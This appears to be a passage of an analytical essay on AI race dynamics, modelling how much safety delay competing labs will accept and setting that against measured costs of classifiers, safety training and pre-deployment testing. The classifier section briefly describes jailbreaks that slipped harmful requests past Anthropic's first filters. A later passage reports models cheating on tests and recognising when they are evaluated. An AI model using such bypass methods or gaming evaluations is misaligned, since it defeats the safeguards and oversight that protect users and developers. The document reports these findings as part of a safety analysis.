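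The online essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that the best public models have an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled human a bit over an hour, and the best internal models on tasks that take a bit under two hours. This is one person's guess about systems outsiders can't measure, but it implies that internal models are a little less than one doubling of task length ahead. If a doubling takes four months, the best developers have up to four months of progress that rivals can't see.

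Estimates of a rival's progress can be far off even when its models have been released. *How far behind are open models?* compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models appear to be four to six months behind on tests with public data, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private data. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

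The choice of test could change how long a delay a leader thinks it can accept. In the example at the start of this section, a leader that believes it is five months ahead would accept a delay of 3.4 months at κ = 1, and one that believes it is nine months ahead would accept 7.3 months. A leader that judged its rival only by public tests could therefore conclude that it had time for about half as much safety work as it actually had. At κ = 0.075, the two delays are 5.0 and 5.9 months.

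### Which facts to disclose

A rival that knew a developer's total computing power would know how fast the developer could go, but not how far along it is. If the two sides' totals are far apart, both have reason to relax, as they do when they learn that they are far apart in capability. But knowing the total wouldn't expose a secret sprint, because a developer could move computers from safety work to capability research without buying any more. To detect that, rivals would need to know how the developer divides its computers between the two.

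Capability disclosures have the most mixed effect. They reassure a leader that is further ahead than it thought, and they warn firms that are pacing together when one breaks away. But in a decisive race, two close rivals that learn they are close both have a reason to cut safety. To support pacing, disclosures have to cover unreleased systems, since those are the systems a firm develops when it sprints ahead.

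If developers disclose their safety spending, each can see whether its rival is also bearing the alignment tax. This matters because two developers who are equally far along can sustain a somewhat longer delay together than either would accept alone. But spending is only a rough guide to how safe the rival's system will be, and a developer that fears catastrophe cares more about that safety than about how much the rival spends.

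Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company. The evaluator could report only whether the company was keeping to an agreed pace, without publishing a capability score. Rivals would then find out about a sprint sooner, but close rivals wouldn't learn exactly how close they were.

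## One developer paying, everyone paying, and making the tax smaller

Agreeing on a pace matters because, in the logistic contest, a developer's chance of winning depends only on the gaps between finishing dates. Suppose three developers are level and a safety measure delays any developer that adopts it by four months. If all three adopt it, each still has a one-in-three chance of winning. If only one adopts it, its chance falls to 27% at κ = 0.075 and to about 1% at κ = 1.

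A shared delay still hurts the winner, who gets the prize later. A common rule may also delay some developers more than others. Even if it slows everyone's progress by 10%, a six-month lead becomes 6.7 months, because the follower must cover the same ground more slowly. A rule that binds every developer in one country still leaves all of them exposed to foreign rivals.

### The price of a month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much safety a lab must gain before it will accept one more month of delay. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for capability research, with a fixed 5% going to safety research and the rest to customers.

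Safety knowledge grows with time, so a lab that slows down understands its systems better when it reaches each level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level, with a system that could fail at any moment. Gan adds up the monthly risks over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 1.39 means a 75% chance, and Gan calls a 0.01 reduction in H a cut of 1%.

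A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all the labs. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business worth B, and the winner also gets a prize worth 3B. Each lab has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, so its expected payoff without a catastrophe is 2B.

If one lab delays by a month at κ = 0.075, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points. That costs it 0.05B, or 2.5% of what it expects. Getting everything a month later costs another 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%. In return, the lab makes only its own research safer, which is a third of the industry's danger. The month is therefore worthwhile only if the same delay by all three labs would cut the cumulative hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or 8.3%. For N labs, the required cut is

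Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is one half here.

Under a common rule, the delay doesn't change any lab's chance of winning, and it makes all the research safer. A month's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the cumulative hazard by r, or 0.25%. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, a racing lab requires a month of shared delay to lower it below 72.9%, while under a common rule, lowering it to 74.9% is enough. If the losers kept nothing, π would be 1 and a racing lab would require a cut of about 16% in the cumulative hazard, even with κ unchanged.

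### How much the numbers can bear

The table gives the results of Gan's baseline and some variations.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three racing labs** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Racing, κ halved** | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| **Racing, κ doubled** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| **Speed doesn't affect who wins** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
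| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule, delay of at most 12 months** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Halving κ lowers the risk by 26 points, but doubling it raises the risk by only six, because the labs soon reach the model's limit on research spending. The common rule nearly halts capability research. The labs still finish in under six years because their computing power doubles every six months, and because cutting the research budget slows research much less than proportionally. For example, cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the finish only from 18 months to 22.

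These figures illustrate a scenario in a November 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Gan used an AI model to help derive the algebra and write the code, and says he checked all of it. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also fitted κ to his assumed 50% research share, where a month's delay cuts the hazard by 8.3%. Without the contest, a lab would require a cut of only 0.75%. The model assumes that the contest explains the difference, so it can't test whether the contest drives the labs.

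Gan reports that removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. But if he first makes each lab count all the danger that its own research creates, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The two figures average 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and a racing lab requires a cut of only 1.7% a month. A common rule would then lower the risk from 25% to about 4%. If the full-speed risk is below 11.8%, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed 50%, so someone who puts that risk at 10% can't use this calibration to estimate how much the contest matters.

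### More firms in the race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Gan's model gives a similar result, with a risk of 53% for two racing labs, 75% for three and 81% for four. Those figures assume that the same total danger is spread over more labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, the labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, of up to five labs.

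Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In a summary of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three work, Dziuda gives the same reason as Tan, that staying out wouldn't protect a firm from a catastrophe. The new claim is that adding firms can push an industry into such a race.

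The critical number of firms also determines whether limits on computing power make the race safer. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it also lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe, because firms spend some of the resources on safety. Above that number, it raises the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The paper also favours a cautious, publicly supported project, which could make private firms more careful even though it adds a competitor.

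### One lab slows down alone

According to UChicago Harris, if a firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down in response, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals may speed up instead.

When one lab slows, each rival's chance of winning rises. The rival now has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But if its chance was below one half, it has also moved closer to an even contest, where an extra month of speed improves its odds more. That is a reason to hurry. With two level labs, only the reason for caution applies, so the rival slows. With more labs, the rivals slow only if

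Π/B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the prize and B is the business each lab keeps whoever wins. The prize must be worth more than three times that business when there are three labs, eight times when there are four, and 15 times when there are five. If the losers keep nothing, the condition always holds. A winner-take-all prize therefore makes each lab race harder, but it also makes level rivals more likely to respond to restraint by slowing down.

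The condition applies only to small changes among evenly matched labs. Gan's baseline, with three labs and a prize of three times B, is exactly on the boundary. Rivals there don't respond to a slight slowdown, but they do respond to a large one.

| One lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only that lab slows | Risk if all labs use that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% |
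| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In every row, one lab's restraint reduces risk by less than a third as much as the common rule does. Most of that reduction comes from the lab's own research. In the top row, the risk would have been about 61% if the rivals had stayed at 50%, so their response lowers it by only about four more points.

In the top row, the restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning falls from a third to about 1%. Under Gan's formula, its expected payoff is about a fifth lower than if it had raced, even after accounting for the lower risk. A milder cut, to 10%, leaves it with a 19% chance of winning.

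If all three labs follow the common rule, each expects more than three times as much as it does from racing. But no lab would follow the rule voluntarily, because at that pace another month of delay cuts the hazard by only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% a racing lab requires. This helps explain why companies might ask to be regulated. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. An agreement among the firms themselves could raise competition law problems. Gan thinks the law could distinguish standards for the pace of research from agreements on prices, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

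A firm can also gain from letting its rival go first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that either release a product immediately or test it first and release it later. An early release wins a larger share of the market but shows everyone whether the product is safe. If the risk that it is unsafe is fairly low, both firms may release too soon. If the risk is higher, each may wait for the other to find out, and fewer products come out early than would maximize the firms' joint profits. If the risk is higher still, neither releases early, with or without competition.

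In the middle range, waiting has a benefit that partly makes up for the delay. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and carry on. After an irreversible catastrophe, the firm that waited would learn too late to benefit.

### Publishing every finding

Labs could also remove the contest by sharing what they learn. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, they all work from the same frontier, so nobody can get ahead. Each lab's research then advances everyone and endangers everyone in the same proportion, so a lab weighs the whole danger against the whole benefit. It accepts a month's delay for a 0.25% cut in hazard, the same threshold as under a common rule. If the labs kept their findings private but speed had no effect on who won, they would require a 0.75% cut for the same delay.

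Full publication goes further than disclosing how capable a system is, because it also gives rivals the means to build one. Even short delays in publishing would restore part of the race. At κ = 0.075, a lab that gained a six-month head start by withholding its findings for six months would win 44% of the time against two level rivals. Never publishing some research would have a similar effect. Each lab would gain by holding something back, so full publication needs enforcement as much as a limit on speed does. The findings would also reach foreign competitors, which Gan's model leaves out.

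In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a narrower exchange, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one particular kind of technology. The two sides can sometimes keep such a pact without outside enforcement. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between them.

### Cheaper safety, faster labs

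Researchers could instead try to shrink the tax by making safety work more productive, but in Gan's model, racing labs respond by speeding up. The table assumes each month of safety research yields more knowledge than in the baseline.

| Gain in safety research productivity | Risk if labs kept research at 50% | Research share racing labs choose | Risk after they speed up | Risk under a common rule |
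|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| **25%** | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| **50%** | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| **100%** | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

The labs give back between 26% and 34% of the gain. When they already have more safety knowledge, another month removes less danger, so a lab that still requires a cut of 8.3% from that month moves faster. The race is still much safer than before.

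Less productive safety research also speeds up the race. If it yields a quarter less than in the baseline, a month's delay never reduces the danger enough to be worthwhile for a racing lab. The labs then spend the maximum 95% on capability research, and the risk rises to 89%.

Requiring every lab to do more safety research leads to a similar offset. If the safety share rises from 5% to 25% and the increase comes out of the share for customers, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to lower risk without slowing the race.

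Stafford and colleagues found that the offset can be larger than the safety gain, because a small improvement can tip both states into using a much more dangerous version of a technology. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs adjust their speed gradually. Stafford and colleagues call the effect risk compensation, in which people take more risk because the action itself has become safer, and distinguish it from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because somebody else will bear the harm.

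In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress favours pacing, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. The firms in their model can also respond to each other, whereas each of Gan's labs picks one research share for the whole period. A smaller alignment tax is therefore more likely to speed up a race if labs can't make their restraint depend on what rivals do.

### When a tax is small enough to need no agreement

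By Gan's numbers, a developer will adopt a safety measure regardless of what its rivals do only if the measure takes little time. Suppose a measure would cut the cumulative hazard by a tenth if every lab adopted it, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 71%. If research otherwise continues as before, a racing lab will adopt the measure alone if it takes less than about 1.7 months. A rule that applied to every lab could justify a measure that takes up to 55 months.

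A measure that falls between those limits is worth taking if every developer takes it, but not if only one does. The range narrows if the danger is smaller. With a full-speed risk of 25%, a lab acting alone would still accept about 1.7 months for a cut of a tenth, but a common rule could justify only about 11 or 12 months. The lower limit falls sharply in a more intense contest. At κ = 1 and a risk of 75%, the lab would accept only about four days.

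A small tax can thus make agreement unnecessary for one measure while the race as a whole still needs it. Labs would adopt quick measures and skip slow ones, however much danger the slow ones would remove. In Gan's model, racing leaves a 44% risk even when safety research is twice as productive, compared with 3.5% under a common rule.

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives another reason for doubt. In it, the tax shrinks towards zero as the speed of safety research approaches that of capability research. If the yearly risk jumps to a fixed level as soon as firms pass the safety threshold, a small enough tax prevents racing. But if the risk starts at zero and grows with the distance past the threshold, both firms may still race however small the tax is. Racing then gains them very little, but it also adds very little risk, because they move past the threshold so slowly.

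With the profit rates used earlier and a 15% discount rate, mutual racing remains an equilibrium as the tax approaches zero if each year of full-speed progress past the threshold adds less than 1.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. Pacing is an equilibrium if it adds more than 0.5 points. Between 0.5 and 1.5 points, both are equilibria, and the firms' choices still depend on what they expect of each other. The race becomes less dangerous as the tax shrinks, so agreement matters less, though the need for it never quite disappears.

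Developers can also improve safety by redirecting computing power instead of taking more time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) compares taking that computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay new capabilities. In the same scenario, with a 75% risk at full speed, using this computing power early lowers the risk to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of services. With a 25% risk at full speed, the risk falls to 14%.

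This version has a regulator and a single lab, so no rival can react. A lab in a race might lose revenue and market share by serving its customers less, and Gan's three-lab model leaves out those losses. The lab might also run short of computing power to divert from customers. Gan notes that, according to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, taking computing power from capability research harms customers less than taking it from them directly, but it delays the lab. In a race, the lab will resist a delay that its rivals don't share.

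The market may pay for safety work that prevents everyday failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Bad advice loses an agency money and damages its reputation, so safety training makes the agency's service cheaper to run. Competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little because it collects only part of the benefit. The model excludes catastrophic risks, where a business can't recover its safety spending by having fewer accidents than its competitors.

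## What safety costs today, set against the size of leads

The race models measure the tolerable tax in months, but researchers usually report the actual tax as extra computing power, points lost on a test or days of testing. To compare these figures with a lead, we need to convert them into time and work out what they delay. Some safety work slows the research behind a developer's next model, while other safety work only makes the current product more expensive, less capable or later to reach customers.

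### Converting costs into months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a way to estimate how much a lab is delayed when it spends less computing power on capability research. Its baseline lab uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Halving the capability research share lengthens the takeoff period by 4.1 months, from 18 to 22.1. The delay is small relative to the cut because research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so half the power still gives about 71% of the speed. The slower lab also does more of its research later, when it has more computers.

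The table applies the same formula to smaller diversions. The last column assumes that research speed rises in proportion to computing power and that takeoff still lasts 18 months at full speed.

| Share of all computing power moved from research to safety | Delay under the square-root rule | Delay if speed rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 18 days | 24 days |
| **10%** | 1.3 months | 1.7 months |
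| **20%** | 3.0 months | 4.0 months |
| **25%** | 4.1 months | 5.4 months |

In the top row, the lab gives up a tenth of its research computing. If that slowed its progress by a tenth, it would finish two months late instead of 18 days. The conversion therefore makes the delay from safety work look small, and it depends on a steady supply of new chips. If the lab's computing power stopped growing, halving the research share would delay it by about seven and a half months, even under the square-root rule.

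We can convert lost capability into time with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150.0, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in late April 2026, a score of 161.3, a gain of about 1.3 points a month. At this pace, a safety measure that lowered a model's score by one point would set its developer back about 23 days. A loss that small would be hard to detect, since the confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3.

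### Screening conversations

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the safety measures with the best-documented overhead. They are separate AI models that read conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and block answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

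According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but raised the computing power needed to answer users by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. Anthropic noted that this rise was not statistically significant.

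In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get around that system by scattering a harmful request across a computer program and asking Claude to reassemble it, or by having Claude refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavorings. They responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, and then looked for ways to run it less often. In the final design, a probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation.

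| System | Computing cost relative to the first version | Serious weaknesses found per million attacks | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First version** | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| **Reads question and answer together** | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| **Small classifier screens first** | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| **Probe screens first** | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

Better protection first raised the computing overhead by half, and then the overhead fell to 3.5% of its original level. The original overhead was 23.7%, so the new one is about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's statement that the new system adds roughly 1% to Claude's computing costs. The final system's robustness advantage is less certain, because its figure comes from a single serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, but that compares the new system with the original estimate of 0.38%, and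 the figures in the table imply a fall of about a third.

All of these taxes fall on the product. They slow research only if the company takes the extra computing power from its researchers instead of charging customers more or serving fewer of them. If Gan's baseline lab did that, an overhead of 23.7% on the 45% of its computing power that it uses for customers would take up 10.7% of the total and delay the lab by about six weeks over the 18 months. An overhead of 1% would delay it by about a day and a half. In about a year, then, Anthropic's researchers reduced the tax from one that might have used up most of a short lead to one that hardly matters. This is the second of Christiano's two responses.

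### Reasoning lost to safety training

Safety training can also make a model less capable. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this in reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They further trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful questions. One set contained short, immediate refusals, and the other contained long chains of reasoning that end in a refusal.

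| Version of the model | Average accuracy on three maths and science tests | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| **Before reasoning training** | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| **After reasoning training** | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| **Safety training with long reasoning** | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| **Safety training with short refusals** | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model almost completely safe by this measure, but it lowered performance by more than reasoning training had raised it. Training on long reasoning erased about a third of the gain and removed only half of the harmful answers. The safety training took between 10 and 15 minutes on eight chips, so almost all of the alignment tax was lost performance.

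The tax varied between models. For a reasoning model from DeepSeek, training on the long reasoning lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by one point and cut harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. For a third model, LIMO-32B, accuracy fell by eight points and harmful answers rose slightly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost less accuracy because the long examples, which a larger DeepSeek model had written, resembled its own reasoning.

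*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much capability models lose in different languages from safety training, comparing each model with its version from before that training. Without this baseline, a model that was always weak in a language would seem to have been weakened by safety training. Huang and colleagues use the same kind of baseline, so their numbers also measure the effect of the training. But they did the safety training briefly at the end, with a simple method, which is probably close to the most damaging way to do it.

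Researchers have since tried to avoid the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parts of a model most important for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) counts the tax as zero if a model reasons at least as well after safety training as before. It aims for that by choosing examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding the model for results that a program can check. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the data from which a model first learns language, and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities.

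A model may also perform worse if its reasoning is kept readable so that people can monitor it for signs of bad intentions. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), one small model became much easier to monitor after training on instruction-following data but performed substantially worse.

If safety training weakens a model's reasoning, it slows the developer's research when the company's own researchers use that model. If they use a version without safety training instead, only customers get the weaker reasoning, but the model with the most access to the company's computers is then the one without safety training.

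### Time spent on testing

Companies often let outside organizations test a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists how long those organizations had. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, which was only spot-checked, so some entries may be wrong. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 and three weeks with GPT-5. The UK's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks.

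Testing periods used to be longer, at least at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a Financial Times report that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the later model o3 had days. METR had longer with o3 (15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR), so access differed between testers.

Time is also an incomplete measure of how much testing happens. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they can't run large tests in the days they have. Tests can also be expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million.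 A leading AI company could easily afford that without slowing its research.

Testing before release delays the product but usually not the research, because the company can train its next model while the testers work, and its own staff may already be using the finished one. In a race for customers, where the release date matters, four weeks of testing sets the company back at most four weeks, and less if the testers start on an early version before the model is finished. In a race to build the first decisive system, the same four weeks of testing might not delay the company at all.

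Some evaluators want testing to happen earlier. Axios quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organization Apollo Research, as saying that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. If companies had to pause to test a model partway through training, or before using it themselves, each week of testing would delay research too. Earlier testing therefore protects best against a dangerous system but is also the most likely to use up a lead.

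### How long leads last

*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reported that GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model has led for as long since. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

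Seven weeks is only a rough guide to a company's lead because the count follows models, and a company can replace its own model at the top. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and the higher-scoring GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later. Anthropic took 12 weeks to release a generally available model that scored higher than GPT-5.4 Pro, which suggests that OpenAI's lead as a company was longer. But that model, Claude Opus 4.8, beat GPT-5.4 Pro by only 0.4 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

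Other errors can make a lead look longer or shorter than it is. A lead is longest on the day a model comes out, so a developer deciding halfway through seven weeks at the top has only three and a half weeks left. The index also covers few unreleased systems, and the top company's internal models may put it further ahead or further behind than the index shows.

Leads over more distant followers are longer. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) put the lag at four months, up from three in Epoch AI's earlier estimate, and the average gap since January 2026 at 8 points. At 1.3 points a month, 8 points would be a lag of six months. They compare the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Progress comes in jumps, so converting points to months can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

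American companies' lead over Chinese ones seems to be about the same size. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, roughly what Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. That gap is a rough estimate because it compares only two models. The strongest open-weight models, which are four months behind, are also Chinese, so China can't be further behind than that. The two figures differ because they come from different methods.

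Testing now takes up a larger share of a typical lead than these short windows suggest. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it and still led for a year afterward. If a company held back a finished model for six months today, the best open-weight models would probably catch up before its release, and customers could get something equally good without paying the company.

### Three weeks of safety work

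The break-even formula shows how much delay these leads allow. The table uses the earlier example, in which safety work raises the chance of a safe victory from 80% to 95% and losing is worth nothing. It treats each follower as the only rival.

| Follower | Lead | Tolerable delay, κ = 0.075 | Tolerable delay, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nearest competitor** | 7 weeks | 4.5 months | 23 days |
| **Best open-weight models** | 4 months | 4.9 months | 2.4 months |
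| **Best Chinese model** | 6 months | 5.2 months | 4.3 months |

At κ = 1, a leader seven weeks ahead would give up about half of its lead, and its chance of winning would fall from 83% to 70%. It would give up about six weeks if losing were worth 0.5, but only 12 days if losing were worth −1, meaning that it considered a rival's victory worse than a catastrophe.

The leader has 23 days for all the safety work it does beyond its rival's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give outside testers some access before release, so the leader loses little ground by testing for a week if its rival does the same. Screening conversations with the newer classifiers would delay the leader by a day and a half even if the computing power came from research. Moving 5% of computing power from research to safety would delay it by 18 days over Gan's takeoff period. Both together fit within the 23 days. The first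 classifiers would have exceeded the 23 days if their computing power had come from research, and so would the four weeks of testing in the European code if research stopped for it. A safety method that lowered the model's score on Epoch AI's index by two points would set the leader back about seven weeks, which is the entire lead.

With κ at 0.075, the leader could do almost all of today's safety work without losing its lead. It could stop research for four weeks of testing, run the older classifiers on compute taken from its researchers, and still have about two months of its lead left. It could instead halve its research share for the whole takeoff period. The unmeasured value of κ therefore matters more than any of the measured overheads, at least for the safety work that developers do today.

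By the same formula, if a leader has a seven-week lead and κ = 1, each percentage point of risk that a measure removes justifies about two days of delay. The newer classifiers would justify their day and a half of delay if they cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.7 percentage points. Three weeks of testing would have to reduce the risk far more, by finding problems serious enough to change what the company releases.

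### Work without a price

Most of the measured alignment tax comes from stopping people from misusing a model. The classifiers block requests for help with weapons, and Huang and colleagues trained their models to refuse harmful questions. Neither was designed to stop a system that pursues dangerous aims of its own, and nobody has shown that today's methods would work on much more capable models.

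Measuring whether a model is safe is getting harder. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn when someone is evaluating them, so evaluators have to guess how they would behave otherwise. He doubted that anyone could easily build a secure box for "a thing that is much smarter than you". Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. The few days Apollo had with the model therefore understate the time a real assessment would take, though nobody knows by how much.

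No one knows how much extra work it would take to align systems more capable than today's, because no method is known to work. Cotton-Barratt expected the need for safety work to peak at about that stage, so the alignment taxes measured so far may be lower than those to come. The closest thing to an estimate is still Yudkowsky's guess of 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. For an 18-month project, that is nine more months, longer than even the six-month lead over the best Chinese model.

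Suppose the nine-month delay would make the system completely safe, losing the race is worth nothing, and the developer is seven weeks ahead. At κ = 0.075, the developer would accept the delay if it thought a rushed system had less than about a 69% chance of being safe. At κ = 1, it would accept only if it thought that chance was below 0.1%.

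## What developers kept and what they dropped under competition

AI companies have had to decide how much delay to accept without knowing how intense the competition is. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each made burdensome safety promises conditional on what its rivals do, but each later delayed its own research to improve its safeguards. Competition therefore did not make them drop every safety measure that burdened them.

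### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage severe risks as their models become more capable. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They note that most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary, so a company can usually rewrite its framework when following it becomes burdensome.

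Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the policy's original commitment to pause training temporarily if the company's models grew faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. On paper, the commitment put no limit on the alignment tax Anthropic would accept.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended that pledge. Anthropic gave a reason close to the race claim. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for, so it dropped the pledge before any rival had forced the choice.

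This argument makes a stronger case for limiting a pause than for refusing one. In the earlier calculation, a developer that cared only about avoiding catastrophe and thought its rival's system was 50% safe would still accept a 21-day delay at κ = 1, or a 9.2-month delay at κ = 0.075.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to find this. Committing to a large alignment tax can therefore distort the evidence that decides whether the tax applies. Two weeks before the policy was rewritten, Anthropic (2026) had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming hard to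 rule out with confidence.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with three commitments that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model** | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
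| **Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk** | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it can |
| **Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers the situation behind the race claim, in which a close rival continues development with weak safeguards. The delay a leader has committed to is also shorter than its lead. If Anthropic is five months ahead and considers three months a significant lead, it has promised to delay for at most two months. If it is only seven weeks ahead, it may have promised nothing. It would also need clear evidence about its rivals' progress, which is hard to get when they use their best models internally before releasing them.

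Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is a form of conditional safety, since it will bear the alignment tax if everyone else does. A single careless competitor is enough to cancel the commitment. Similarly, in the model by Han and colleagues, one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones.

Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to models that it calls highly capable. In version 3.0, it defined these as models that could compress roughly two years of AI progress into one. In April, it clarified that this meant doubling progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that a steady rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI, because a steady trend gives less reason to expect an acceleration.

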